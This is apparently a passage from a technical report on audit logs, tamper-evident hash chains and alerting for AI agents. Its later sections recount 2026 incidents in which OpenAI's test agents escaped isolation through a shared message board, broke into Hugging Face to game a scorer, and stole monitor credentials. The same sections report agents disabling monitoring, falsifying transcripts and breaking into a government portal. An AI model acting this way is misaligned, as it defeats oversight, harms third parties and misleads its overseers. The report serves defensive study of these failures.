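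The receiving service has the best evidence of whether the payment went through, and it may have the only evidence of calls made with a stolen token. But the service chooses what to log and how long to keep it, and the company may have to ask for the entries.

A shared trace identifier lets an investigator combine these logs. The harness creates the identifier when task 5081 begins and sends it with every call. The gateway and the accounting service include it in their own log entries. A search for the identifier would find the harness's entry recording that note 88 was in the model's input, the gateway's entry recording that rule 12 allowed the call, and the service's entry for payment 9313.

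The identifier also makes it easier to find payments with no matching call in the harness's log, which may point to a stolen token or a logging failure. But an identifier doesn't prove where a request came from, because a thief who has seen one can copy it. Companies often set their tracing software to keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for finding slow requests, but an audit log has to include every payment.

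### What OpenTelemetry and MCP provide

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for logging generative AI, with standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens used. If vendors follow them, a company can search the logs of several products in the same way.

These conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August.

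Greptime (2026), a vendor's history of the conventions, lists changes in five successive versions. One version renamed the field that identifies the model provider, so an alert rule that searched for the old name could stop finding anything after an update. Later versions added conventions for MCP and retrieval.

Versions of the conventions from late 2025 made prompts, tool arguments and tool results opt-in, so software was not supposed to record them by default. Under that default, the trace would show a call to the payment tool but not the account number. Deployers should check this setting in their version before relying on the log.

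*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no audit log of its own. Its Logging feature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, lets a tool server send log messages to the agent's software. The server writes these messages about its own work, and the feature doesn't require anyone to keep them.

The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates its Logging feature. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), new servers should use OpenTelemetry or, if they run locally, write to their error output. Logging will continue to work for at least twelve months.

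The same revision documents how an MCP message can carry a trace identifier but does not require one. The official Ruby library passes the identifier through unchanged and leaves developers to connect it to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Some software already makes the connection, such as a Go package described in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) that puts the identifier in each request so that the agent's and server's entries form one trace.

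Two other changes affect how investigators should count calls. If a connection breaks during a call, the agent's software must send the call again under a new request identifier. When a tool needs more information, such as a confirmation from the user, the software repeats the original call with the answer attached. A single payment may therefore appear in the log as two requests. An investigator would need the sample record's call identifier to recognise the repetition, and the accounting service's log to check whether the payment went through twice.

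The revision also removes session identifiers from the protocol. A company that used them to group an agent's calls will have to use trace or task identifiers instead.

When an agent calls a tool over HTTP, the request headers must now include the method and the tool's name. A gateway can use these headers to decide whether to allow a call, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It could also log the tool's name without reading the message body. This log would be enough to count payments but not to detect the false account number, which is normally in the body.

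### Storage, redaction and review

A company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day will produce 1.83 million records in 183 days, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. They take up about 1.8 GB at 1 KB each, or about 37 GB at 20 KB each, a size that leaves room for some text from the inputs and results.

Storage does become a problem if the harness saves the model's full input with every call, since agents like Codex resend the whole conversation each time. If each step adds 5 KB, a task with 100 requests would take up about 25 MB. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards would take up 500 KB, which is another reason to put references in the record instead of copies.

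Sensitive content is a larger burden. The company can use software to remove passwords, bank details and other private material before saving a record, but masking every bank account number will also remove the best evidence of the fraud.

The company could instead replace each account number with a keyed hash, which is calculated using a secret key. Investigators could then tell that the note and the payment contained the same number without being able to read it. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because an intruder could hash every possible eight-digit account number and look for a match.

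Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full contents of each event and store them separately from the log, which contains only a hash of the contents and a few details such as the time and tool name. Each event has its own key. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over three keys, and the auditor can't read the rest.

This method depends on the company's cooperation. The software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read everything in the batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't permanently erase the event's contents, because the software can derive the key again. To do that, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key.

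Somebody also has to read the records. At 30 seconds each, reading the records of all 10,000 daily calls would take 83 hours a day, so people can review only the few that a search or an automated rule selects. The searches depend on how the company structures its log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of their structured records with text searches of an ordinary log. When they looked for a particular policy check in a simulated prompt injection, the text search returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, and the structured search returned only that one. A text search for the delegation behind a destructive action returned 13 entries, one of them relevant. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, and they compared their system with plain text logging rather than a mature product, so the advantage over a good commercial tool is probably smaller.

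### How a hash chain exposes a change

An intruder who has read the sample record might want to change account 4471 to the supplier's real account. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i-1) is the previous value in the chain, ‖ denotes concatenation, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

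In a simplified version that can be worked out by hand, each record is a payment amount. Each chain value is calculated by multiplying the previous value by 7, adding the payment and keeping the last three digits, starting from 0. The table shows three payments before and after an intruder changes the second from £950 to £450.

| Entry | Original payment | Chain value | Payment after tampering | Recalculated chain value |
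|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £412 | 412 | £412 | 412 |
| 2 | £950 | 834 | £450 | 334 |
| 3 | £127 | 965 | £127 | 465 |

If the intruder changes the payment but leaves the stored chain values alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 334 for the second entry instead of 834. A more careful intruder would replace the chain values too, making the log consistent again. But if the company had already sent the final value, 965, to its auditor, the auditor would see that the log now ends in 465. Without a trusted copy of a later value somewhere else, nobody can tell the rebuilt chain from the original.

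The toy rule is too weak for real use because a £1,950 payment would produce the same values as a £950 payment. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

Even a strong hash function can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the £950 payment had bypassed the gateway, the log would contain only the payments of £412 and £127, and its final value would be 11. The auditor would also have received 11, so the two values would match.

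A hash chain also doesn't show that a record is true. An intruder who controls the harness when it writes an entry can falsify that entry, and the chain will still be valid.

### Write access and outside anchors

The simplest protection is to send each record promptly to a separate log system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. Different people should administer the agent and the log system, or one stolen password could give an attacker control of both.

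Some storage services prevent anyone from changing a file for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits.

A log that the company controls may not be enough in a dispute with someone else. Suppose the accounting service claims that the company authorised the payment, and the company produces a log that shows otherwise. The service has no reason to trust that log. To prove that it hasn't changed the log since a given date, the company needs to have placed a chain value somewhere outside its control by that date. Engineers call this anchoring.

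The company might give the hash to an auditor, get a signed timestamp for it from an outside authority, or publish it in a public log. Each option requires the other side to trust whoever keeps the hash. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a public blockchain avoids the need to agree on a keeper in advance. But the blockchain holds only the hash, so if the company loses the records, the hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

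### Tests of Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that combines a hash chain with a blockchain anchor. It groups events into batches, with 100 events per batch in the main tests. Within a batch, it hashes the events' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check that an event belongs to the batch using about seven other hashes, without seeing any other event. The prototype then combines the batch's value with the previous one and publishes the 32-byte result.

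With all the protections on, the prototype took a median of 48 microseconds to log an event and used 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes. The protections add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, but the paper's abstract incorrectly gives the totals as the added amounts. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the prototype was completing a batch and signing its anchor. These delays hardly matter for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model.

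At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the company with 1.83 million records, it would cost about $42 on the secondary network or $126,000 on Ethereum. At 10,000 calls a day, a batch of 100 takes about 14 minutes to fill, and an intruder could still rewrite its events until the system anchors them.

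The researchers tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In the last row of the table, an intruder keeps two versions of the log that are identical up to a certain point, and can give different people different histories.

| Tampering | Detected by hash chain alone | Detected with batches | Detected with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
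| Deleted event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final event because no later entry could expose them. Judging by the results, the simulated intruder also didn't recalculate the later hashes after an edit. A real intruder with control of the log could, and the chain alone would then detect nothing. Without anchoring, the same intruder could also rebuild the batches. The bottom row is therefore the most relevant to a serious attack, and only anchoring helped there.

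The events came mostly from a program that imitated an agent's work, although the researchers also measured the delays on 38 events from real coding tasks. They didn't compare blockchain anchoring with signed timestamps or other cheaper methods. The results are good evidence that the cryptography works and adds little overhead, but they don't show how the system would perform in a real investigation.

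### Evidence that crosses company boundaries

When agents from different companies work together, an investigator may have to rely on saved files, without access to either company's systems. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents an evidence package designed for this situation. It covers agents that communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for finding other agents and giving them tasks.

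The package contains selected records of an exchange and the links between them, such as which agent description led to which network address. The software hashes both and signs a receipt for the whole package. An investigator can later check the signature and hashes without connecting to either company. If they are valid, the software checks the records against a set of rules. For example, it reports a problem if an agent chose a partner whose description closely resembled a trusted agent's but came from a different publisher.

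Alshammari and colleagues ran 240 exchanges in which a small language model selected the agent's actions. Half contained one of six planted problems, and the rest were similar but had no planted problem. The software identified all 120 problems and the record responsible for each, with no false alarms. It took a median of 1.6 milliseconds to check a package. In a separate test on larger packages, this rose to 31 milliseconds for one with 1,000 records and links.

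The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers designed the problems together with the rules for finding them. The model also chose the same action every time within each set of 20 similar runs, so the 240 runs, all on one laptop, cover only a few distinct situations.

Alshammari and colleagues also did not systematically alter signed packages to test whether the software would detect the changes. The claim that it detects tampering rests on established cryptography and on intact packages passing the checks. They acknowledge that the signature also gives no protection against events that someone left out before signing, or against false records that agree with one another.

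The software also does not determine why something happened. If an agent retrieves a forbidden web address, the software reports the same problem whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

### Witnesses and missing entries

Sardianos and colleagues propose HANSARD, an architecture meant to reveal missing events as well as altered ones. Nobody has tested it, and they report no prototype or measurements.

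In HANSARD, separate programs called witnesses log each time an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. The witnesses keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and agents can't give the witnesses instructions. Each witness numbers its entries. If its log of tool calls goes from 41 to 43, an investigator knows entry 42 is missing, and the system can raise an alert as soon as entry 43 arrives.

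An investigator can't use the numbers to detect a call that never passed through a witness, and a witness under an attacker's control could skip a call without numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no company can solve this problem with its own logs alone. They propose that each company involved run its own witnesses and continuously publish hashes of their logs. If the purchasing company's witness omitted payment 9313, the accounting service's witness would still have a record of it, and an investigator could find the discrepancy.

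Publishing hashes also helps reconcile keeping evidence with protecting privacy. A company could keep the hashes for years at little cost and delete the sensitive contents sooner, subject to any legal minimum. If someone else had kept a copy of the contents, the hashes would show whether it was genuine.

Sardianos and colleagues would also limit what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence. With one complete, sealed log, investigators could describe what the witness recorded. To claim that note 88 caused the payment, they would have to rerun the task many times with and without the note and compare the results. To name a responsible person or company, they would also need independent witnesses at more than one organisation.

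Investigators may be unable to rerun the task if the provider has changed the model since the incident. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues recommend that investigators make no claim about the cause. They also leave open whether it is practical for companies to run witnesses at all five points in a busy system.

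## How log entries become alerts, and what the 2026 incidents showed

Even a log that nobody can secretly alter helps against a fraudulent payment only once someone reads the right entry. Companies use software to choose which entries a person should review. The software may choose the wrong ones, or the person who gets the alert may decide to let the agent continue. OpenAI's staff made that decision in June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into another company's servers.

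### Four ways to pick out an entry

The simplest method is a fixed rule, a condition that someone writes in advance, such as a payment above £5,000 or a connection through Tor. A rule needs only a few fields from each log entry and takes very little computing power to run. Whoever gets the alert can see what set it off. But an attacker who guesses the limit can stay below it, and people can only write rules for attacks they have thought of.

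A behavioural baseline is a model of what an agent normally does, which software builds from past logs. The software raises an alert when the agent departs from the baseline, so nobody has to describe suspicious behaviour beforehand. If the purchasing assistant has paid about 40 invoices a week for six months, 300 in one afternoon would stand out. But a new agent has no past logs, and an agent's normal behaviour can change overnight when the vendor updates its model. If an attacker was already active while the software was learning, the baseline will include the attacker's behaviour.

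Sequence detection looks at several entries in order. Leong's detector, which flagged an email after a memory lookup, is a simple example. OpenAI adopted a broader version after its staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and restored it to a limited group after making several changes, including monitoring the whole trajectory, meaning all the agent's steps in a task. Sequence detection needs an identifier that links the steps. It can miss an attack that spreads over several sessions or agents, and it can raise false alarms on ordinary work, as Leong's detector did.

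A company can also have another language model review the agent's work. The reviewing model can read the user's request, the documents the agent read, its tool calls and, if the company has it, the agent's written reasoning, so it can flag problems that nobody listed in advance. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer.

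Having a model review log entries costs far more than applying a rule. A newer OpenAI system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The reviewer can also be too weak. In an experiment in its *Progress Report* (2026), the research group METR gave AI agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for signs of it. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so a cheap reviewer that works on today's agent may not work on its successor. The reviewer also reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may be able to mislead both.

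The purchasing case gives each method something to find, and each could still fail.

| Method | Possible alert in the purchasing case | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The account number isn't in the supplier register | Someone has already copied the false number into the register |
| Behavioural baseline | The company has always paid this supplier at another account | Suppliers do change banks, so staff may be used to dismissing this alert |
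| Sequence detection | The assistant saved bank details from an outside email and later paid with them | The two sessions have no identifier in common |
| Review by a model | Nobody confirmed the new bank details with the supplier | The reviewer gets only the second session, which looks routine |

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, which makes every detection method less useful. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. These numbers are invented, but a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be very good by the standard of Leong's experiments.

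The share of alerts that are true is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of calls that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here p is 0.00001, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so the share is 0.9%, or about one alert in 112. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend 168 hours finding nine malicious calls. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since the share of true alerts would still be only 1%. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alerts in a million calls.

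The company could run the detector on whole sessions instead of individual calls. Suppose the million calls come from 20,000 sessions of 50 calls each, and the ten malicious calls all come from two hijacked sessions. If the error rates stay the same, the detector would flag 1.8 hijacked sessions on average and about 20 of the 19,998 ordinary ones. One alert in 12 would be true, and staff could check all the alerts in under four hours.

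That improvement assumes equal error rates for calls and sessions, but the detector could be wrong about any of the 50 calls in a session. If it flagged every session that contained a flagged call, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary session would be 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. It would flag about 976 ordinary sessions, leaving staff with almost as many alerts to check as before. To get down to 20, the detector has to use the rest of the session to clear suspicious calls, for instance by finding the employee's request that explains a payment to a new supplier.

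| | Each call judged separately | Each session judged as a whole | Each session flagged if any call is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| True alerts | 9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 20 | 976 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 8% | 0.2% |

Judging whole sessions also carries a risk, because a detector with a 90% detection rate has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two hijacked sessions. A detector that judges individual calls gets five chances to catch each of these sessions, and one alert may be enough to expose the rest. But a detector that misses one malicious call will probably miss similar calls in the same session, so five chances help less than they would if they were independent.

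Many companies will want to combine methods by running a simple rule on every call and having a model review the calls it flags. If the model keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 8 of the 9 true alerts and 50 of the 1,000 false ones remain. The model reviews only 1,009 calls instead of a million, but it can't catch a malicious call that the rule missed.

### The alerts around the Hugging Face break-in

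The early alerts at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were correct. The company was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. It ran the agents without the safeguards in its products to measure their full ability, and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, where they left messages for each other. They found a way through it to the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

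The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents, with no outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which included a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could find a way to get a pass from it.

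The table follows the account that OpenAI gave in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones | Responders trace it to a test of hacking ability whose agents are using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
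| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of Artifactory late the previous day | Responders find signs that someone has administrator-level control of Artifactory. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
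| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual identity-related calls at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |

The alert of 27 June came a day after agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory, and two weeks before the break-in. Responders found the cause, but this may have made the alert seem harmless, because a port sweep is expected from an agent in a hacking test. The important question was whether the agent was sweeping its assigned target or the company's own network, which can't be determined from a label such as "evaluation traffic".

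An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

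OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole break-in. The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the break-in. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents took hundreds of secrets from a company store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

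The connection to Hugging Face became clear when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records, after each had held part of the explanation for several days. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face which Hugging Face credentials had turned up, so that the company could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence, along with the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

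### Shared credentials and findings that did not travel

OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same Artifactory credential so that they could install software packages. The agents used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and a permissions check would have found nothing wrong. A log entry under that credential could have come from any of these agents. With a separate credential for each run, investigators could have listed the runs that used the board and cut them off individually.

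Despite the shared credential, responders traced the June port sweep to a particular test. OpenAI removed the credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages.

The responders of 27 June knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Their response mostly dealt with Artifactory's security. Staff blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests that agents could make, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The leaders resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. The leaders might not have resumed the tests if they had known that agents from separate tests were working together.

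An alert should therefore link to related earlier findings. The alert of 5 July and the June investigation both concerned Artifactory and the same family of tests. If the alert had opened with a link to that investigation, its readers would have learned about the message board at once. OpenAI now plans fixed severity levels for such behaviour, each with a required response, and clearer rules on who can stop a run.

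### How far this applies to customers' agents

If an attacker compromises an agent, its deployer could also dismiss a correct alert or be unable to tell which agent used a shared credential. The service under attack may be the first to notice, as in this incident, when Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The case is much weaker evidence on whether monitoring would catch an attacker. OpenAI ran the agents, the models and the network, and it could read the agents' full reasoning, which its customers may not get. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and one reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". They tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, which a human attacker would have good reason to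 do.

A monitor that can detect an agent breaking its limits may still miss an agent with a poisoned memory. OpenAI's monitors check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. The purchasing assistant's reasoning would contain no sign of deception, because the assistant believed the false account number was the real one.

Even the agents' transcripts need checking. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records.

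Public accounts of other incidents seldom contain enough detail for a comparison. Manifold Security, which sells security software for AI, collected 59 reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

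### Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide

After the break-in, OpenAI set two time limits. Its monitoring models should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

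Together, these targets allow an hour from detection to a pause, compared with the five and a half hours it took on 19 July. They don't limit how long an agent can misbehave before a monitor detects it. They also make the false-alarm rate more important, because every alert that staff can't quickly dismiss now stops an experiment. If that happens often, researchers will want the monitors to raise fewer alerts, and the monitors may then miss more misbehavior.

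OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its searches for this behaviour. METR and Redwood did not confirm the estimate. Their investigation excluded OpenAI's response and planned improvements, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Even if the estimate is right, a page a day ahead would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, which happened despite an alert two weeks earlier, on 27 June.

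METR and Redwood separately examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The results therefore don't settle the claim about the newer system. The evaluators found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring, and they estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this.

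Gaps in coverage reduce any detection rate. If a monitor catches 90% of the attacks in the traffic it reads, and attacks are spread evenly across all traffic, it catches between 68% and 85% of all attacks at those levels of coverage.

Agents can also interfere with a monitor. In October, Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had done so. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), two internal coding tasks had exposed ways to disrupt the monitoring, and nothing stopped either run automatically.

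By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop a run, a system called Control Room. It gives every research task an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A monitoring model can also stop a task. OpenAI says such a monitor caught a model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training in September.

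For OpenAI's most advanced research, if Control Room breaks down, the models can't run until it recovers. Elastic made the opposite choice for Cursor, where a logging fault never delays the agent. Elastic's approach suits a business that can't let a logging fault stop all its developers from working, but it gives an attacker a reason to disable the logging first. Control Room removes that incentive, but its faults occasionally stop the models. It also speeds up only the last step, which is stopping a run once someone has decided to. On 27 June nobody made that decision, so a faster way to stop the run would have made no difference.

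### Searching old records

Companies can also search their logs for incidents that triggered no alert. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for unrequested activity by its agents on outside systems, and expects this to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

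The search is slow as well as expensive. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that in late September OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity, two months after it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September, for example, it discovered that agents had entered an Australian state government website in June. Complete logs had apparently existed for some of these events, since OpenAI was able to find the events later, but the logs had prompted no timely warning.

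Reading transcripts closely costs even more relative to the amount of material. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the Hugging Face incident. Its investigation, including some experiments, used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR also warns that its data omitted a small part of the agents' communication.

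Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar behaviour by its own agents but missed an incident that it later disclosed as its fourth. A search of old transcripts can therefore confirm that incidents happened without ruling out others. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, 141,000 harmless transcripts would also produce 141 false alerts, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real incident among them.

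Most deployers have much less to search. The company with 10,000 tool calls a day could search six months of records in minutes with ordinary software. If its supplier told it that account 4471 was false, it could look for that number in every payment, note and email it had kept. Deployers are more likely to lack the relevant records than to have too many to search.

### When the log goes quiet

OpenAI's business customers lost part of their audit logs in this way without any attack. In November 2025, OpenAI split an internal service into several smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish entries in the logs. For about three months, the logs omitted events such as the creation and deletion of API keys, service accounts and users. An unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of the logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries.

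After a customer noticed that log entries were missing, OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix in a little over two hours, but it could restore only some of the entries. The restored entries don't show who took each action or from which network address. For some kinds of change, OpenAI could reconstruct only the most recent one. If an intruder had created an API key in December, the customer might now find an entry for the key but no evidence of who created it.

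OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event, much as Elastic does for machines that stop sending entries, and is adding a second place to store the details of who acted. A customer who created a test key every Monday and looked for it in the log on Tuesday would have discovered this fault within about a week.

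## Telling customers and third parties about a compromised agent

OpenAI learned about the gap in its audit logs from a customer. If an agent is compromised, the vendor may notice something odd first and have to warn the customer. The vendor often has too little information to prove an attack, and the customer won't look for the missing evidence until someone tells it to.

### From an alert to a notice

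Suppose the model provider behind the purchasing assistant keeps requests for 30 days. On 16 September, it searches them and finds emails to several customers about a change of bank. The emails are supposedly from different suppliers, but they all give account 4471. Only the provider could have noticed the shared account, because each customer has just one of the emails.

The provider's staff first have to confirm what happened. The shared account number is good evidence of fraud, but the model's traffic doesn't show whether any money moved, and the staff can't call the supplier.

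Next, the provider has to work out whose agent it is. Each request carries an API key, which may belong to the purchasing company. But if an agent vendor uses one key for 200 customers, the provider can identify only the vendor. If an agent has attacked an outside service, the provider may have only a web address in a tool call to identify that service.

The vendor also needs to know whom to tell at the customer, but the account may list only the developer who opened it or the department that pays the bills. If the warning goes to a mailbox that a compromised purchasing assistant reads, an attacker who controls the assistant could have it delete the message.

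The provider also has to decide what it may disclose. Its suspicion rests partly on other customers' emails, so it can pass on the account number but probably not the emails themselves. If an intruder has taken over the customer's account, a detailed notice would show the intruder how much the provider knows. Under zero data retention, the provider would have had no stored requests to search.

Finally, the customer must be able to find the event in its own logs. It can't use the provider's request identifiers to do this if its harness didn't save them. The invoice number, amount and account number work better because the accounting service has them too.

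A vendor that hosts the whole agent can more easily confirm the event and identify the customer, but it still has to find the right person to contact and decide what to send.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had much better evidence in June 2026, when one of its own agents broke into an Australian government website without any outside attacker. OpenAI still took a month after finding out to tell the government.

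The website was a portal run by the agency Services Australia for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The timeline below draws on The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Times are Australian. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

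| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent researching public spending on medicines fails to get non-public data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal and copies public and non-public files |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the break-in while reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia |
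| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and rate the impact as low. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, learns of the incident, and the portal goes offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |
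| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The government heard about the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find it and another 30 to report it. The unread inbox, which drew a lot of criticism, delayed the warning by a day and a half, but the choice of inbox also affected who handled it. Security staff treated the warning as a report of a flaw to verify and fix, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office.

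OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the hearing two explanations. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said its staff had thought of the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported.

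The route they chose resembles the one OpenAI uses for flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, in a copy from August 2025, lists security mailboxes, national cyber response teams and private reports on GitHub as preferred channels. These channels suit a flaw nobody has exploited, but after a break-in the recipient also needs to find out what the intruder did and who else must know.

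According to the email, the model had run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model reached personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Eight days later, Services Australia was still checking its own logs for anything else the model had done. If the first message had included exact times, source addresses and the requests sent to the server, staff could have searched for them immediately.

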